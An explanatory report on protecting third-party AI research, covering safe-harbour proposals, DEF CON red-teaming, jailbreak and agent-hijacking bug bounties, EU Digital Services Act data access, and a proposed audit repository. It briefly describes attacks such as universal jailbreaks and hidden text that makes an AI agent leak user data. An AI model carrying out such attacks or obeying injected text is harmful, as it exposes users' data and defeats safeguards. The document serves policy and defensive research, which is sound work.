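Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a developer would not sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting flaws. Without it, American developers could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is an anti-hacking law, or under a copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks. The promise would not protect researchers from criminal charges, which only governments can rule out.

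Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would also try not to close researchers' accounts. It could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or it could review suspensions on appeal and restore accounts it had closed unfairly.

Attackers could claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues propose that the protection depend on what people do. Someone who published a dangerous jailbreak without warning the developer would lose it. This works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine the evidence afterwards. It works less well for account bans, because a developer may have to decide within minutes whether to block someone who is asking about a pathogen. Having universities approve researchers in advance would help, but the proposal would make a university responsible for any misuse by people it approved, so a cautious one might approve only harmless projects.

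Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft. But a year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protections.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, offered them a standard promise to adopt. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service and agrees not to take legal action over it. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* does not name any frontier developer that had adopted it. Anthropic's older disclosure programme displayed HackerOne's safe harbour for ordinary security research, but the entry for AI research is blank in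 a record from May 2026, possibly because nobody had filled it in.

Anthropic's current bug bounty policy excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, though it invites people to report them by email. It also gives Anthropic "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher is acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had called it the most important condition of a legal safe harbour that companies give up this kind of discretion.

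### Public red-teaming since DEF CON 2023

In August 2023 about 2,200 visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tested language models from eight AI developers. Each visitor had 50 minutes at a laptop and a list of challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or make a false claim. The visitors did not know whose model they were using. They produced more than 17,000 conversations. In one, a participant got a model to agree that nine plus ten is 21. The organisers held back the detailed results for months so that the companies could respond first.

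The event showed that people with no special access can find faults through ordinary conversation. It couldn't show how common those faults were in normal use, because participants were trying to cause them and had less than an hour. Unpaid volunteers also did a great deal of testing for the companies.

The organisers used a different format in August 2024, when 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and reported behaviour that its documentation did not explain. A panel from the institute judged the reports, paid for successful ones and decided what to change in the documentation. This was an improvement for the participants, who could earn money and see their reports lead to changes, but the developer still decided which reports to accept.

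### Flaw reports and bug bounties

Coordinated flaw reporting is a compromise between publishing a flaw at once and letting the developer keep it secret indefinitely. In the version that Longpre and colleagues recommend, the finder promptly tells the developer and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, to give the developer time to fix the flaw. The finder can then publish the details even if the developer objects, unless that would break the law.

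Anthropic's reward programme for jailbreaks gives the company much more control. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of questions, if it reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic decides which findings deserve a reward, and its rules do not mention appeals.

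OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bug bounty to the public in March. It covers problems such as hidden text that makes an AI agent leak a user's data. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for them. OpenAI says selected applicants in one of these, on biological risks, can earn up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, twice the earlier maximum.

Secrecy about jailbreaks is harder to justify when participants want to warn another company. In its older policy on ordinary security flaws, Anthropic promised never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. The jailbreak programme includes no such promise, so someone whose technique also works on a competitor's model may need Anthropic's consent to tell the competitor. Computer security has neutral coordinators that pass a report to every affected company, and a similar body for AI could solve this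 problem.

Low-quality reports are a burden, especially since AI tools can write convincing ones in seconds. OpenAI requires agent-hijacking attacks to work at least half the time. Under its older policy, Anthropic asked for a working demonstration and let staff close purely theoretical reports written by AI. These filters are sensible for attacks but could exclude rare failures. A model that gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 200 conversations will do so about 5,000 times in a million, but nobody could reproduce that failure half the time.

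Bounties also leave much of the work unpaid. Suppose 100 people each spend 40 hours looking for a jailbreak and one wins $35,000. The average pay is $8.75 an hour, and 99 people earn nothing. Their failures are still useful to the developer because they suggest the safeguard is hard to break. A fixed fee for documented attempts would be fairer and would also produce a record of how much effort the safeguard had withstood.

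### Social Science One and the Ad Observatory

Social media is the closest precedent for researchers depending on a company for evidence. In 2018 Facebook agreed to supply data to academics through a new organisation, Social Science One. Academics would choose the projects and charitable foundations would pay for them, so the company could not reward friendly researchers or exclude critics.

But Facebook still controlled the data. It took almost two years to release the main dataset, partly because of privacy concerns. In 2021 it admitted that an error had left about half of its American users out of the data, so researchers had to reconsider work they had already done. The researchers had been selected independently, but they had no way to check whether the data was complete.

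The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, tried to avoid this dependence. Volunteers installed a browser extension that sent the researchers copies of the political advertisements they saw on Facebook. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the researchers behind the project. Facebook said it had to protect users' privacy under an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but a senior FTC official publicly rejected that explanation. Volunteers could still send in advertisements, but the researchers lost other access to Facebook that they used for their work.

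### How Article 40 vets researchers

The EU responded to such problems by legally requiring companies to give researchers access to data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it gives researchers two ways to request data. Under Article 40(12), researchers ask the platform for data that is already public, such as posts. Those working for nonprofits can also use this route, according to ANCOM's *Researchers' access to data*. Under Article 40(4), researchers from a research organisation ask a national regulator for internal data, such as which posts individual users saw.

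To get internal data, a researcher applies to the regulator in their own country or directly to the one where the platform is based, which for most large platforms is Ireland. The researcher's regulator gives an opinion, but the platform's regulator decides. Applicants have to show, among other things, that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need it to study a systemic risk, such as harm to elections. If the platform's regulator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it has to suggest an alternative.

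Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own experience of this in *If at first you don't succeed*. With a colleague, they applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened in October 2025, to study how paid political content spread during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused in February, after about 80 working days, because the application failed five of seven criteria. Although the team worked full-time at Dutch universities, they had not even proved that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

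Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for some of this and conclude that applicants need help from their universities' lawyers, data protection officers and security staff. They are probably right about the current rules, but a procedure that requires so much support favours wealthy universities. A regulator could easily ask for a missing translation before judging the rest of the application.

National regulators had received 49 applications for researcher access to data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). There seems to be no public count of approvals and refusals. By comparison, a French committee handles roughly 750 applications a year for confidential administrative data, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*. This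 suggests that vetting can work at a much larger scale, at least when the data belongs to public bodies, which have less reason to resist sharing it.

### Enforcement and its limits

Enforcement has so far concentrated on public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) puts the part for researcher access at €40 million. X had accepted only 4.7% of requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). The access it did offer was equivalent to a package anyone could buy for $5,000 a month (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

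The netzpolitik.org article *Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission's decision also treats more than two months as an undue delay and lets eligible researchers collect public data automatically without the platform's permission. That would give a project like the Ad Observatory a much stronger legal position in Europe.

Researchers can also sue for access to data. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International access to public data for a study of Hungary's elections. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it had waited too long to go to court. German courts usually expect applicants for urgent orders to act within a month or two, as Alvarado Rincón and colleagues explain, so a researcher who negotiates for longer than that may lose the chance to get data before a vote.

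Even successful applicants may receive incomplete data. Stravato Emes cites studies in which platforms' research tools left out about half of the content on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. A similar weakness undermined Social Science One. Researchers can compare the platform's data with what volunteers see on their own screens, as the Ad Observatory did.

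Article 40 may soon apply to AI more directly. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports from a conference talk that ChatGPT has been designated a very large search engine. If so, researchers could request internal data about how people in the EU use it, although the law would do little to help them examine a model that OpenAI keeps for its own staff.

Most people will never apply for internal data, but they may want to read what auditors found. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish risk assessments and independent audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) presents a public library where readers can search these documents with an AI assistant and get page references. They can learn, for instance, that the auditor FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting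 minors for the second year in a row. The search matches exact words, so it can miss passages that use other terms. The larger obstacle for AI assessments is that developers don't have to publish most of the documents.

### An access procedure for an AI assessment repository

Any access procedure for a repository of confidential AI audits is still a proposal. The European experience suggests that someone other than the developer should decide on applications, and that applicants should be able to correct simple mistakes. The repository could have three levels.

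| Level | What it contains | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Public summaries | Audit cards, main findings, a list of withheld items and a log of access decisions | Everyone |
| Vetted access | Transcripts, detailed scores and redacted reports | Researchers at universities, nonprofits and news organisations, or individuals with a sponsor |
| Restricted evidence | Working jailbreaks, unpublished tests and training records | Vetted researchers with a specific need, in a secure room |

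The list of withheld items matters because nobody can request a record without knowing it exists. European platforms have to publish catalogues of their data for this reason, although the rules on EUR-Lex do not require the catalogues to be complete.

The criteria would be public and the same for critics and friends of the industry. Applicants would state their question, explain why they need the evidence, disclose their funding, describe their security measures and promise to publish what they find. The keeper would explain why an applicant failed any criterion. Developers could object only on listed grounds, such as security, and the keeper would decide.

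For example, a team from two universities might want to know whether twelve assessments of medical advice overlooked errors in Bengali. The team would request the transcripts and the test questions, which evaluators still use.

| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The team applies |
| 5 | The keeper notices that one university has sent no security plan and asks for it |
| 12 | The plan arrives, and a 30-day limit for the decision begins |
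| 22 | By the deadline for objections, one developer has warned that transcripts from three assessments would expose a safeguard |
| 42 | The keeper grants transcripts from nine assessments, refuses the other three for security and refuses the questions because the team has not shown that it needs them |
| 50 | The team appeals against both refusals |
| 70 | An independent panel lets the team read the other three sets of transcripts in a secure room, but upholds the refusal of the questions |

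The process, including the appeal, takes ten working days less than Goanta and Iamnitchi waited for their first decision. The panel consists of a researcher, a security specialist and a patient representative, none of whom works for the keeper or for a developer whose records are involved. Before the team publishes, the developers have ten days to point out secrets, but they cannot ask for changes to the conclusions. The panel settles any dispute.

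If the panel had refused everything, the team could have tried again with a narrower request. The public log would also have shown what the team asked for and why the panel refused. Journalists and legislators could then see any pattern of refusals on one subject, such as training records.

Leaks are the main danger. The keeper could mark each copy to trace leaks, but even a secure room cannot stop someone from memorising a jailbreak. Some methods should therefore probably be shared only with the people fixing the flaws they exploit.

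The cost to the keeper looks manageable. If the repository received 200 applications a year and each took three days of staff time, the keeper would need about three full-time employees, plus the panel, the secure room and technical staff. A small university might spend more on applying than the keeper spends on deciding, but a standard contract and a shared secure room would spare it much of the legal and technical work that Goanta and Iamnitchi describe.

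### Seats for affected groups

Researchers choose questions that interest them and that journals will publish, which may not be the questions that matter most to patients, job applicants or people who speak less common languages. Longpre and colleagues mention a proposal by the Algorithmic Justice League, an American advocacy group, for audits that involve the communities an AI system affects. These communities could report harms and also help decide what evaluators test.

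Critics usually object that companies and agencies consult people for show and then do what they had already planned. A seat on a board does not prevent this, since a single vote may never change a decision. Affected groups would have more influence if they had a specific power, such as choosing a tenth of the tests each year or casting one of the three votes on the appeal panel. If the keeper considered one of their tests too dangerous or expensive, it would have to explain why in public.

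Representatives would also need pay, training and access to the evidence. Otherwise only people with free time or a wealthy employer could do the job, and they would have to vote on material they had not seen. Paying each representative $500 a day for 20 days a year would cost $10,000, or 1% of the price of a $1 million audit.

Choosing the representatives is harder. A national patients' organisation may know little about Bengali speakers, and some advocacy groups take money from technology companies. Organisations could nominate candidates and disclose their funding, and the keeper could draw names by lot for fixed terms. A lottery would stop the keeper from picking the most agreeable candidates, though the person drawn might seldom attend.

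There seems to be no evidence yet on whether such seats improve AI assessments. A repository could find out by letting representatives choose a tenth of the tests for two years, with the same budget per test as the rest. Independent reviewers who did not know who had proposed each test could then compare how many serious, previously unknown flaws each group of tests revealed.
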